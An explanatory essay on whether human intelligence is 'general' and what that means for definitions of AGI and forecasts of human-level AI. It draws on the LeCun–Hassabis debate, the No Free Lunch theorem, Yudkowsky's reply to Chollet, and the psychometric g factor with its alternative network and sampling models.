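# Is Human Intelligence General, and What Follows for Claims About Human-Level AI

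## What does it mean to say that human intelligence is not general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive work. Most definitions set that range by comparison with people. Depending on the definition, an AGI could do what a person can do, what a well-educated adult can do, or the work that employers pay people to do. The comparison rests on an assumption, usually unstated, that people are the one known example of a general intelligence. Some computer scientists reject this assumption. They hold that evolution fitted the human mind to a limited class of problems, and others who share this view add that much of what people achieve depends on knowledge that individuals and cultures have built up over time. If they are right, the usual way of defining AGI may be flawed, and so may forecasts that machines will one day match people at every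 task.

A good deal hangs on the word "general", which got into the name rather casually.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud worried about an arms race between automated military powers. He used it for the machines that would run this race, which he described as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". His examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such a system had to be able to replace a human brain in this work, but it did not have to be conscious or built like one.

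The name in use today arose separately, around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that existing systems were "weak", and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also liked the echo of "general intelligence" in psychology, where IQ tests aim to measure something called the g factor. Goertzel, who by his own account spread the term, did not take "general" literally, and he concedes in the same piece that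 "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

The definition in the book did not mention people. As Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues quote it in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), it covered systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. People have since become central, partly because researchers want to measure progress and need something to compare AI systems with. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, call human capabilities "a key reference point" and propose to score AI systems against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had already taken the ten parts of its AGI measure from a psychological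 model of human abilities, as Fortune (2026) reported.

In a February 2025 talk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "human intelligence is actually quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore a misnomer for human-level AI, according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. When the argument resumed that December, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder.

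### Four meanings of "general"

Two people can disagree about whether humans are general simply because they mean different things by "general." People use the word in at least four senses, and it helps to name each one.

Universal generality is the ability to solve any computable problem, meaning any that a computer program could solve. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the idea its standard form, which they called universal intelligence and defined as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. An environment is computable if a program could generate its responses to an agent's actions. Almost none of these environments resemble anything a person has ever encountered. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that Legg and Hutter found human intelligence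 "far too limited" to serve as the model for their definition.

A system has learn-anything generality if it could learn any task given enough time, memory and data, even if it can't do the task today. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this meaning to Hassabis, who compares the brain with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program because it never runs out of storage. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. An agent that is flexible only within some set of domains has "limited domain generality". He puts humans and other animals in this category, with different but overlapping sets of domains. Whether a person could learn a task also depends on how much time is allowed. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast a person processes information and asking whether 120 years would be enough, but someone who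 allows unlimited time will get a different answer.

Wide competence is a more modest kind of generality. It means being able to do reasonably well the many different things that people care about, such as planning a journey, following a conversation, using a kitchen knife, or noticing that a colleague is upset. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet used "generality" in roughly this way, to mean adaptability across the tasks and domains of human experience. He added that this is "general" only in a limited sense, because his frame of reference was human cognition. Most working definitions of AGI also describe wide competence, even when they are worded differently.

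The last meaning comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is a statistical summary of those positive correlations. It describes how people differ from one another on tests written for people. It does not measure how much of the space of possible problems the tests cover, and Chollet observed that test designers leave out tasks no human can do, since including them would be pointless. The gap between a test score and breadth is easier to see in machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that an excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assuming broad capacity beyond that kind of task.

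Simple arithmetic shows that a person can be general in one of these senses but not in another. Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a new AI system. When a visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913, it fails, and its makers explain that it is a human-level AI and that most people cannot do that either. A nurse who runs a busy ward, brings up two children and speaks three languages clearly has wide competence. But if she tries to multiply 317 by 913 in her head, she will probably lose track of the partial products, while a pocket calculator solves the problem instantly. She is plainly not general in the universal sense. With pencil and paper she will get 289,421 in a minute or so, which seems to support learn-anything generality, at least until the numbers are too long to multiply in a lifetime.

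### Fluid intelligence and crystallized knowledge

The nurse learned long multiplication from a teacher, who had learned it through a long line of other people. The critics' other main claim is about this reliance on knowledge from others. The usual terms for it go back to the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in 1943 divided adult mental capacity into two kinds.

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little help from specific prior learning. A traveller uses it when she works out how to buy a ticket from a machine in a language she cannot read, by pressing buttons and watching what changes. Crystallized knowledge consists of the facts, skills and methods she has already learned, and psychologists call the related ability crystallized intelligence. At her home station, she knows what a day return is and when the cheap fares start, and she buys her usual ticket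 while thinking about something else. She also uses some crystallized knowledge at the foreign machine, since she already knows what tickets are and that machines sell them.

People can solve the same problem with either. John Horn, Cattell's student and collaborator, liked a puzzle about a hospital with 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and are wearing one shoe. Half of the rest, who have two legs, are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who remembers school algebra writes *x* for the number of one-legged patients, who wear *x* shoes. Half of the other 100 − *x* patients wear two shoes each, which adds 100 − *x* shoes, so the total is 100 whatever *x* is. A child who has never seen algebra might instead notice that the two-legged patients, half with two shoes and half with none, average one shoe each, just like the one-legged patients, and so reach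 the same answer with very little schooling.

Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, examined the letters between Cattell and the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb and concludes that Cattell took his distinction from Hebb, renaming Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Hebb had been testing patients in Montreal after brain surgery. Four of them had lost the left frontal lobe, yet none showed a reduced IQ on the standard test, though the evidence was thin because only one had taken it before the operation. Hebb came to think that a person may need much more intellectual power to find a better way of doing something than to keep doing it afterwards. An injured adult could then keep a respectable score by relying on what he had learned earlier. Cattell acknowledged in print that Hebb had independently stated "two thirds of the present theory".

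The two kinds of ability also age differently. Cattell thought that fluid ability grows until adolescence and then slowly declines, and that in adult life "the peaks of performance are determined by the crystallized abilities". *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* summarises later work, which moved the fluid peak to young adulthood but kept the general picture, with crystallized intelligence still growing well into adult life. In Cattell's account, retold in *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*, babies are born with fluid ability and form crystallized intelligence by using that ability on the world. How much they form depends partly on what their surroundings offer, and children from better-off homes get more chances to learn.

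AI researchers do not always use the word "intelligence" for the same half. LeCun, borrowing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, describes it as "what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). That is close to the fluid side alone, while a definition that counts everything a competent adult can get done includes both.

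Cattell's description of fluid ability as "purely general" can also be misread. He meant that it works on any material, new or old, whereas a crystallized habit belongs to a particular field. He did not claim that people can solve, or learn to solve, every computable problem, so his theory is consistent with the view that the human mind is specialised.

### The argument in outline

The case against human generality, and against the claims people build on it, has two premises and two proposed conclusions.

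- The specialisation premise: human intelligence is specialised. People are able within a limited class of problems and weak or helpless outside it.
- The knowledge premise: human performance rests on accumulated knowledge, some of it a person's own learning and much of it the work of other people, living and dead.
- The conclusion about definitions: AGI is a badly defined term.
- The conclusion about forecasts: predictions that machines will match people at everything are mistaken, or too unclear to be right or wrong.

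Few of these writers accept all four. Goldfeder and colleagues argue from specialisation to the conclusion about definitions. They rely mostly on evolution, arguing that natural selection honed the skills needed to survive in the physical world and that people overrate their own breadth because they cannot see their blind spots. LeCun and Chollet also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning or search method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet combined both premises in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is largely "externalized", held in civilisation more than in brains. The Machine Intelligence Research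 Institute (MIRI) published a reply the same year that disputed his use of the theorem.

Neither conclusion follows from the premises as they stand. The fact that humans are specialised shows that AGI is badly defined only if a definition of AGI must describe something general. Goldfeder and colleagues add this premise when they write that a definition that claims to be general "must actually be general in a meaningful way". A reader who uses AGI as a loose label for human-level AI, meaning AI that performs as well as people on a stated set of tasks, can agree that people are specialised and give up only the name. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this answer and reply that the name matters when it is used to state the goal of a whole field.

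Other critics reach the same conclusion from different premises. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) relies on the premise that a comparison with humans needs a fixed human standard, and that people vary too much in culture, schooling and access to tools to provide one. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, starts from the fact that rival definitions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. That objection would hold even if human intelligence were general in every sense.

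The conclusion about forecasts needs still more support, and LeCun's own views show this best. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he calls it a fallacy to suppose that human intelligence is general. Just before that, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He scoffs at people who expect AGI within a year or two, but because of what he sees as the limits of language models, not because human intelligence is specialised. Yampolskiy also holds that human intelligence is specialised, but he is more alarmed because he concludes that a truly general machine would be far beyond people. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, denies that a machine needs "general" intelligence at all to reach the human level.

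To conclude that the forecasts are mistaken, a critic has to name something that people have and machines will not get, such as an ability that evolution gave people and engineers cannot reproduce, or a kind of knowledge missing from everything a machine can learn from. The critic can conclude only that the forecasts are unclear without making any claim about what machines can do, by showing that nobody has settled which tasks "everything" includes or which people the machines would have to match.

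## Does the limited range of problems people can solve show that their minds are specialised?

The case for the specialisation premise begins with things people do badly, several of which Chollet lists in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People cannot hold enough in mind to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and they plan poorly beyond a few years. They navigate well in two dimensions, noticeably worse in three, and hardly at all in four.

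Chollet's best example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of dots on a page. The problem becomes very hard as the number of dots grows, but when there are only a few, people quickly find a route close to the shortest. When they have to find the *longest* round trip instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always moves to the farthest remaining dot. He argues that people solve such puzzles by eye, using brain systems that evolved for getting about on the ground, and that these systems don't help them find the longest route.

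The dots are better evidence of specialisation than the multiplication, because a weakness can also come from limited capacity. Someone who cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their head has too little working memory, and would fail at any task that needed as much, whatever it was about. A specialised mind would do better at some kinds of task than others even when they made similar demands on memory and time.

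Goldfeder and colleagues rely on a broader pattern, Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that walking or catching a ball feels easy to people but is very hard to engineer, while chess feels hard but turned out to be easy for computers. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a passage in which Moravec pictures human competence as a landscape, with computers rising like floodwater. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. Height represents how important a skill has long been for survival. So how difficult a task feels to people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for anything else. That seems right, but it shows that human ability is uneven, and uneven ability can still cover a wide range of problems.

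Yampolskiy, in the published version of *Human ≠ AGI*, looks for tasks that no unaided person could learn. Software can estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording, recover a password from the sound of typing, and predict whether someone smokes from a photograph of the back of the eye. By his definition, people are not general if there is even one task that something else can learn and they cannot. His reasoning is valid, but the standard is severe, because a creature that could learn everything except how to identify smokers from retinal photographs would also fail it. He also cites programs that can do these tasks, but no experiment in which people trained for years and failed.

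LeCun's favourite example, which Yampolskiy also quotes, is a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose a surgeon cuts one of an infant's optic nerves and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres' signals, always in the same way. The brain still receives every part of the picture, but points that were neighbours no longer arrive side by side. LeCun is certain that the visual cortex, whose connections are mostly local, would never learn to see as well as it would have without the device.

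A test on artificial networks suggests that wiring designed for one kind of data does not prevent learning from another. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used convolutional networks, which have local connections because engineers designed them for images. LeCun compares the visual cortex to such a network. The networks were given tables of data about such things as airline delays and clicks on adverts, with each entry treated as a pixel, although neighbouring entries in a table may be unrelated. They still learned to predict the outcomes, and the paper proves bounds on their errors that explain most of this success. LeCun claims only that a shuffled eye would not reach "the same level of quality", which is easy to believe.

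### Chess and blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess. The best programs play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. People call him good because they compare him with other people.

LeCun had made the same point more bluntly in December 2025 on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people think of themselves as general "but it's simply an illusion", and said of human chess, "We suck". Hassabis replied on X that it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

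Chess is weaker evidence for specialisation than it looks. LeCun himself says that people have too little memory, and search too slowly, to explore the tree of possible moves, which is again a limit on capacity. The example also shows that the best human play is poor compared with what is possible, but this doesn't tell us how many things people can learn to do. Chollet draws nearly the opposite lesson from chess in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge that went into it was useful outside similar board games, whereas Kasparov could also hold a conversation.

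Chess is a weak example in Hassabis's reply. People invented it for other people, and a game that nobody could play would not have lasted, so it is no surprise that chess suits human minds. The 747 is a better example, because engineers could not choose how air behaves.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it is circular to defend human generality by pointing to how much an average educated adult can do, or to how people can train for anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Both defences, they say, define generality by what humans do and then hold humans up as the model of it, and both rely on blind spots that people cannot see. The mathematician Richard Hamming, whom Yampolskiy quotes, noted that dogs smell odours that people cannot and that there are wavelengths of light people cannot see, and asked why it should be surprising if there are also thoughts that people cannot think.

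This explains why people would feel that their intelligence is general even if it were not. It cannot show that it is not, because a mind with no blind spots would feel the same. People have also found some of their blind spots, including those on Yampolskiy's list, and can sometimes work around them. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a student who knows some algebra can work out that it has sixteen corners.

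### The No Free Lunch theorem

In his 2017 essay, Chollet claimed to know "for a fact", from the No Free Lunch theorem, that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) reproduces the passage. If he was right, the theorem settles the question, and nobody needs to test people on dots or chess.

David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, for machines that learn from examples. He and William Macready then proved a version for search, which means looking through many options for a good one. According to the learning version, every fixed rule for making predictions from examples does equally well on cases it has not seen, when averaged over all possible problems.

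For example, a forager finds red, green and yellow berries, and each colour is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. She tries the red and the green, finds both safe, and has to predict whether the yellow is safe too. She could follow a rule of guessing that yellow is the same as green, or a rule of guessing the opposite.

| Red | Green | Yellow (not yet tried) | "Same as green" | "Opposite of green" |
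|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight worlds. Whatever she has seen of the red and green berries, exactly two worlds fit it, and they differ only in the yellow berry. Any guess about the yellow berry is right in one of those worlds and wrong in the other, so every possible rule, however clever, averages 50%.

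Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the general formula in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If there are *k* possible answers and every way of assigning answers to cases is equally likely, the expected share of mistakes on unseen cases is (*k* − 1)/*k*, for any method and any training data. This is the error rate of blind guessing, which is one half with two answers and nine-tenths with ten. The proof is essentially the same as for the forager, because after any amount of training, each possible answer to the next case is as likely as before.

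Even the spread of results across all possible histories is the same for every prediction rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning, from the record so far, whether the day's porridge will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in each of three histories, two mistakes in each of another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

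*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists who choose from the same set of learning algorithms. Both test the algorithms on held-out data, but the first picks the one that does best and the second picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first.

Applied to people, the argument is that a human brain is a way of getting from experience to predictions, and that it does no better than chance when averaged over every possible problem. So if people do better than chance on some problems, they must do worse than chance on others, and their intelligence is specialised for the problems they are good at.

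### A world with patterns in it

The forager learns nothing about yellow berries because the example treats all eight worlds as equally likely, which leaves nothing to learn. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who reasoned this way would, after a thousand years of blue skies, think a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that assuming equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. That people would fail in such a universe is therefore little evidence against the generality of human intelligence, because nothing else could succeed there either.

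Goldblum and colleagues make the difference between that universe and this one measurable using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a string of a million ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the chance that one can be shortened by *k* bits or more is at most 2^(1−*k*), so at most about one string in half a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data are much more compressible. In the team's tests, trained networks compressed the labels of most of the tables, and of two standard collections of photographs, to far less than the size of a plain list.

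This also explains how one learner can be good at many things. Real-world problems in different fields tend to have short descriptions, and neural networks are biased towards solutions with short descriptions. Even an untrained language model with random settings tends to produce simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues note that engineers once built separate systems for vision, speech and text, and that a single type of network, the transformer, now handles all three.

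Wolpert accepts some of this, writing that "in no sense" do his theorems advocate equal weights. He argues that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, and that saying the real world is not uniform does not show which method suits it. He regards a preference for short programs as one more assumption about the world, and thinks those who use it against his theorems have chosen an assumption that gives them the result they want. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has no better justification for his own weights. They keep a more modest result that does not need equal weights. Any method that works from data alone fails in some situation where another method succeeds. Every such method needs a bias, a leaning towards some patterns over others.

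So if people learn in anything like this way, they must have biases too. But a bias can be very broad. Expecting simple patterns is a bias, and it helps with berries, grammar and the orbits of planets. Lattimore and Hutter call this kind of bias universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another, though no real computer could run the ideal learner they build on it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that everyone, including every scientist, constantly relies on a bias towards simplicity and structure.

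In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet still cited the theorem but conceded that the tasks that matter in our universe do not fit its assumption. He based his view that people are "highly specialized" on evolution and on failures such as their difficulty in finding the longest round trip. This argument is better than the one from the theorem, though less sweeping.

Goldfeder and colleagues revisited the theorem in 2026 and added a version about resources. They argued that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task shrinks to zero, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, which is not true of all tasks. A child who learns long multiplication can use that one method to multiply endlessly many pairs of numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues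 accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete for the same resources. Which happens more often has to be determined by experiment, not from the theorem.

A rule for choosing among algorithms is itself a learning method, as Wolpert says of his two scientists, so the theorem applies to it too. Yampolskiy therefore makes the opposite mistake when he suggests that an AI could avoid the theorem's limits by holding many algorithms and choosing the right one for each problem.

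### Counting what a brain can hold

The other mathematical argument needs no assumption about which problems are likely. Its conclusion, as Goldfeder and colleagues put it, is that the space of possible functions is "unimaginably vast" and people can represent "an infinitesimal fraction" of it.

Suppose the forager now judges berries by yes-or-no features, such as whether they are shiny or grow in clusters. With *n* features there are 2^*n* possible kinds of berry. A complete policy specifies whether to eat each kind, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible policies. Two features give 4 kinds and 16 policies, three give 8 kinds and 256 policies, and ten give 1,024 kinds and a 309-digit number of policies. For the million optic nerve fibres in LeCun's example, treated as simply on or off, the number of possible policies is 2^(2^1,000,000).

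Suppose a brain has *B* bits of state. It can be in at most 2^*B* states, so it can hold at most 2^*B* policies. To be capable of every policy on *n* features, it would need *B* to be at least 2^*n*. Nobody knows the value of *B* for a brain, but the exact figure hardly matters. A brain with 10^15 bits would have room for every policy on 49 features, but not for every policy on 50.

This is correct, and it rules out universal intelligence in anything finite, not only in people. A machine with a million times as much memory as that brain could manage 69 features, 20 more than the brain, but not 70. If falling short of 2^(2^*n*) makes a mind narrow, then every computer that anyone will ever build is narrow too.

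The count also gives every policy the same importance. Nearly all of the policies it includes have no pattern at all, so a brain could hold one only by storing a separate answer for every kind of berry. People are very bad at these policies, but so is everything else, and the policies have no obvious use. The count doesn't depend on *which* policies a brain can hold, either. A creature that used its 2^*B* states for tiny variations on a single skill would get the same score as one that spread them over cooking, algebra and raising children.

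### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he granted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he argued that the brain and today's large AI models are general in the sense that they can learn anything, and he called both approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk sided with him.

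This point has some merit. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same table by hand, so they can carry out any computation that a computer can. The limit of *B* bits then no longer applies, because the paper serves as extra memory.

But this kind of universality is easy to achieve. An old home computer with unlimited storage would have it too, and nobody would call that computer "extremely general", as Hassabis calls the brain. Carrying out a program is also much easier than discovering which program fits the facts. With unlimited time, a person could try every possible program in order of length until one matched the data. If the right program were only 100 bits long, shorter than this sentence, the search could take about 2^100 attempts. At one attempt per second, that would take around three trillion times the age of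 the universe.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused anything. They say that people are neither universal nor able to learn every computable task. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines but will grant it, because they care about what people can do with "finite memory, finite time, and finite attention". This is a good answer. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions before each move, and a clerk carries it out by hand at a minute per position. The clerk would play exactly as well as the program but would take nearly two years to make the first move.

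Their next step is less convincing. They say that under these limits people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", which repeats the counting argument. But they restrict their own goal for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, to useful tasks, partly to exclude an infinite number of useless ones. That restriction is sensible, but if useless tasks do not count against a machine, they should not count against people either. The small share of possible problems that people can solve is then very little evidence that their minds are specialised.

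### Coin flips, an octopus and the Moon

Even if people are not universal, they could still be more general than other intelligent systems. Chollet's 2017 essay suggested that they are not. He wrote that all the intelligent systems we know are highly specialised, the octopus in being an octopus and the human in being human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply, responded with an example about coin flips.

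A machine that always gives a 73% chance of heads is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule, a formula from early probability theory, works on a wider range of coins. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads in a row it gives tails one chance in six. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can also learn that another coin comes up heads only 7% of the time. A person shown the sequence heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip, which neither rule can do. Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above the person. It is an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation by its simplicity, and no real machine can carry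 it out.

Each method in this series copes with a wider range of situations than the last, at least in a world that has patterns. In a world of pure noise they would all do about equally badly, as we would expect from the No Free Lunch theorem. So "more general" has a clear meaning, and one system can be more general than another without being good at everything. Yudkowsky thinks the problem humans solve is more general in this sense than the one octopuses solve, and that this is why people, but not octopuses, have walked on the Moon. He adds that people are not absolutely general, since they would "stop working" if the charge of an electron today had nothing to do with its charge yesterday.

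Chollet had also asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus, since brains seem to come with built-in expectations about hands and eyes. Yudkowsky allows that the part of the brain that controls movement might be unable to adapt, like the machine that always predicts 73%. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73% but can change its estimate with new data. Either way, people can also use other parts of their brains. He expects that people given a console and an octopus-like robot would learn to drive it, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

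This seems a successful reply to the claim that all intelligence is equally specialised. But comparing people with octopuses is less straightforward than comparing the coin-flip methods, each of which can do more or less everything the previous one can. Yampolskiy is right that human abilities do not include all the abilities of other animals. Bats find their way by echo, and octopuses change colour to match the seabed. Anyone who says that people are more general than octopuses has to weigh camouflage against flying to the Moon. Most people would readily give more weight to flying to the Moon, but they are judging by human interests.

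LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, accept that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". The remaining question is how wide the human range is, and the answer depends on what it is compared with. Chollet illustrates this with the human body, which evolved for running on the African savanna. People can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, but they would not survive on the surface of Venus or in almost any other part of the universe. Chollet calls human bodies general in a limited sense and also extremely specialised, and thinks the same is true of minds. He adds that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective".

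## Is general intelligence a single measurable quantity in people or in machines?

Psychologists have been scoring people on "general intelligence" for more than a century. The scores only compare people with one another, and the way psychologists calculate them leaves out how much humans can do as a species. Giving the same tests to a machine therefore wouldn't settle the argument about which tasks should count.

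### How psychologists calculate g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman looked at how schoolchildren did in several subjects, including music. Those who did well in one tended to do well in the rest. The table shows the correlations between four of his six measures. A correlation of 0 means no connection between two sets of marks, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

| | Classics | French | Maths | Music |
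|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | |
| French | 0.83 | – | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | – | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |
| Loading on g | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Spearman proposed that each mark depends on one ability common to every subject, which he called g, and on another specific to that subject. A subject's loading is the correlation between its marks and g. If g is all that connects two subjects, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For French and maths this gives 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66, and the observed correlation is 0.67. All six correlations in the table are within 0.03 of their predicted values.

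Squaring a loading gives the share of that measure's variation associated with g, which is 77% for French and 42% for music. The average across Spearman's six measures is 63%. Modern test batteries usually give between 40% and 60%, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, g accounted for 38.9% of the variation among 76,783 people on four short tests, according to *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, which also reports that changing some of the tests produced scores that correlated at 0.8 or more with the original ones. As a statistical finding, g is about as well established as anything in psychology.

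The correlations behind g do not depend on average scores. If every child in Spearman's sample had gained twenty marks in maths, none of the correlations in his table would have changed. Tasks that nobody can do, or that everyone does perfectly, such as recognising one's own mother, also add nothing to g, because there are no differences in performance to correlate. A species that could do only six things could have a strong g factor, as long as the individuals who were good at one were usually good at the other five. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a general factor in pigeons, but this does not imply that pigeons can learn to do any task.

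### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) ask whether g, the general factor of intelligence, is more like the temperature of a room or an economic index. The readings of ten thermometers in a room rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but it doesn't cause any of them.

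Spearman thought general intelligence, or g, was a single quantity, like temperature. He came to describe it as a "mental energy" that flows through the whole brain. Later researchers have proposed that g reflects processing speed, working memory or the efficiency of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that after a century of research there is still no agreement on what g is.

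Even if one of these proposals is right, it doesn't follow that people have an all-purpose reasoning faculty. A weak electricity supply makes every appliance in a kitchen work badly, so in a survey of kitchens, those with good toast would also have good coffee and plenty of ice. The results would show a strong general factor with a single cause, even though each appliance does only one job.

Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation in 1916, in which the mind contains a very large number of small units, called bonds, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds, each independently as likely to be strong as weak, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 36 bonds, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though the model includes no general ability. Simulations have since confirmed that sampling can produce the observed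 pattern as well as a single ability can. Thomson never said what the bonds were, which weakens his account. Critics also objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest.

In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and others introduced in 2006, abilities start out separate and help one another to grow. A child with a bigger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can guess more words from their context. The model borrows its equations from ecology:

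*dx*ᵢ/*dt* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of one ability, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and surroundings. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much another ability *j* helps it, and the sum runs over all the others. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it receives.

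If two abilities each have a limit of 10 and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2, both settle at 12.5. If a girl's limit for vocabulary is 15 and her limit for reasoning is still 10, her vocabulary reaches 17.7, which raises her reasoning to 13.5. In a population where the two limits vary equally and are uncorrelated, the final abilities would still correlate at about 0.38.

Van der Maas and colleagues show that if every ability helps every other equally, their model predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor on which all the tests load equally. Testing people only once therefore can't show which explanation is true, however many people and tests are included, and this explains much of the stalemate.

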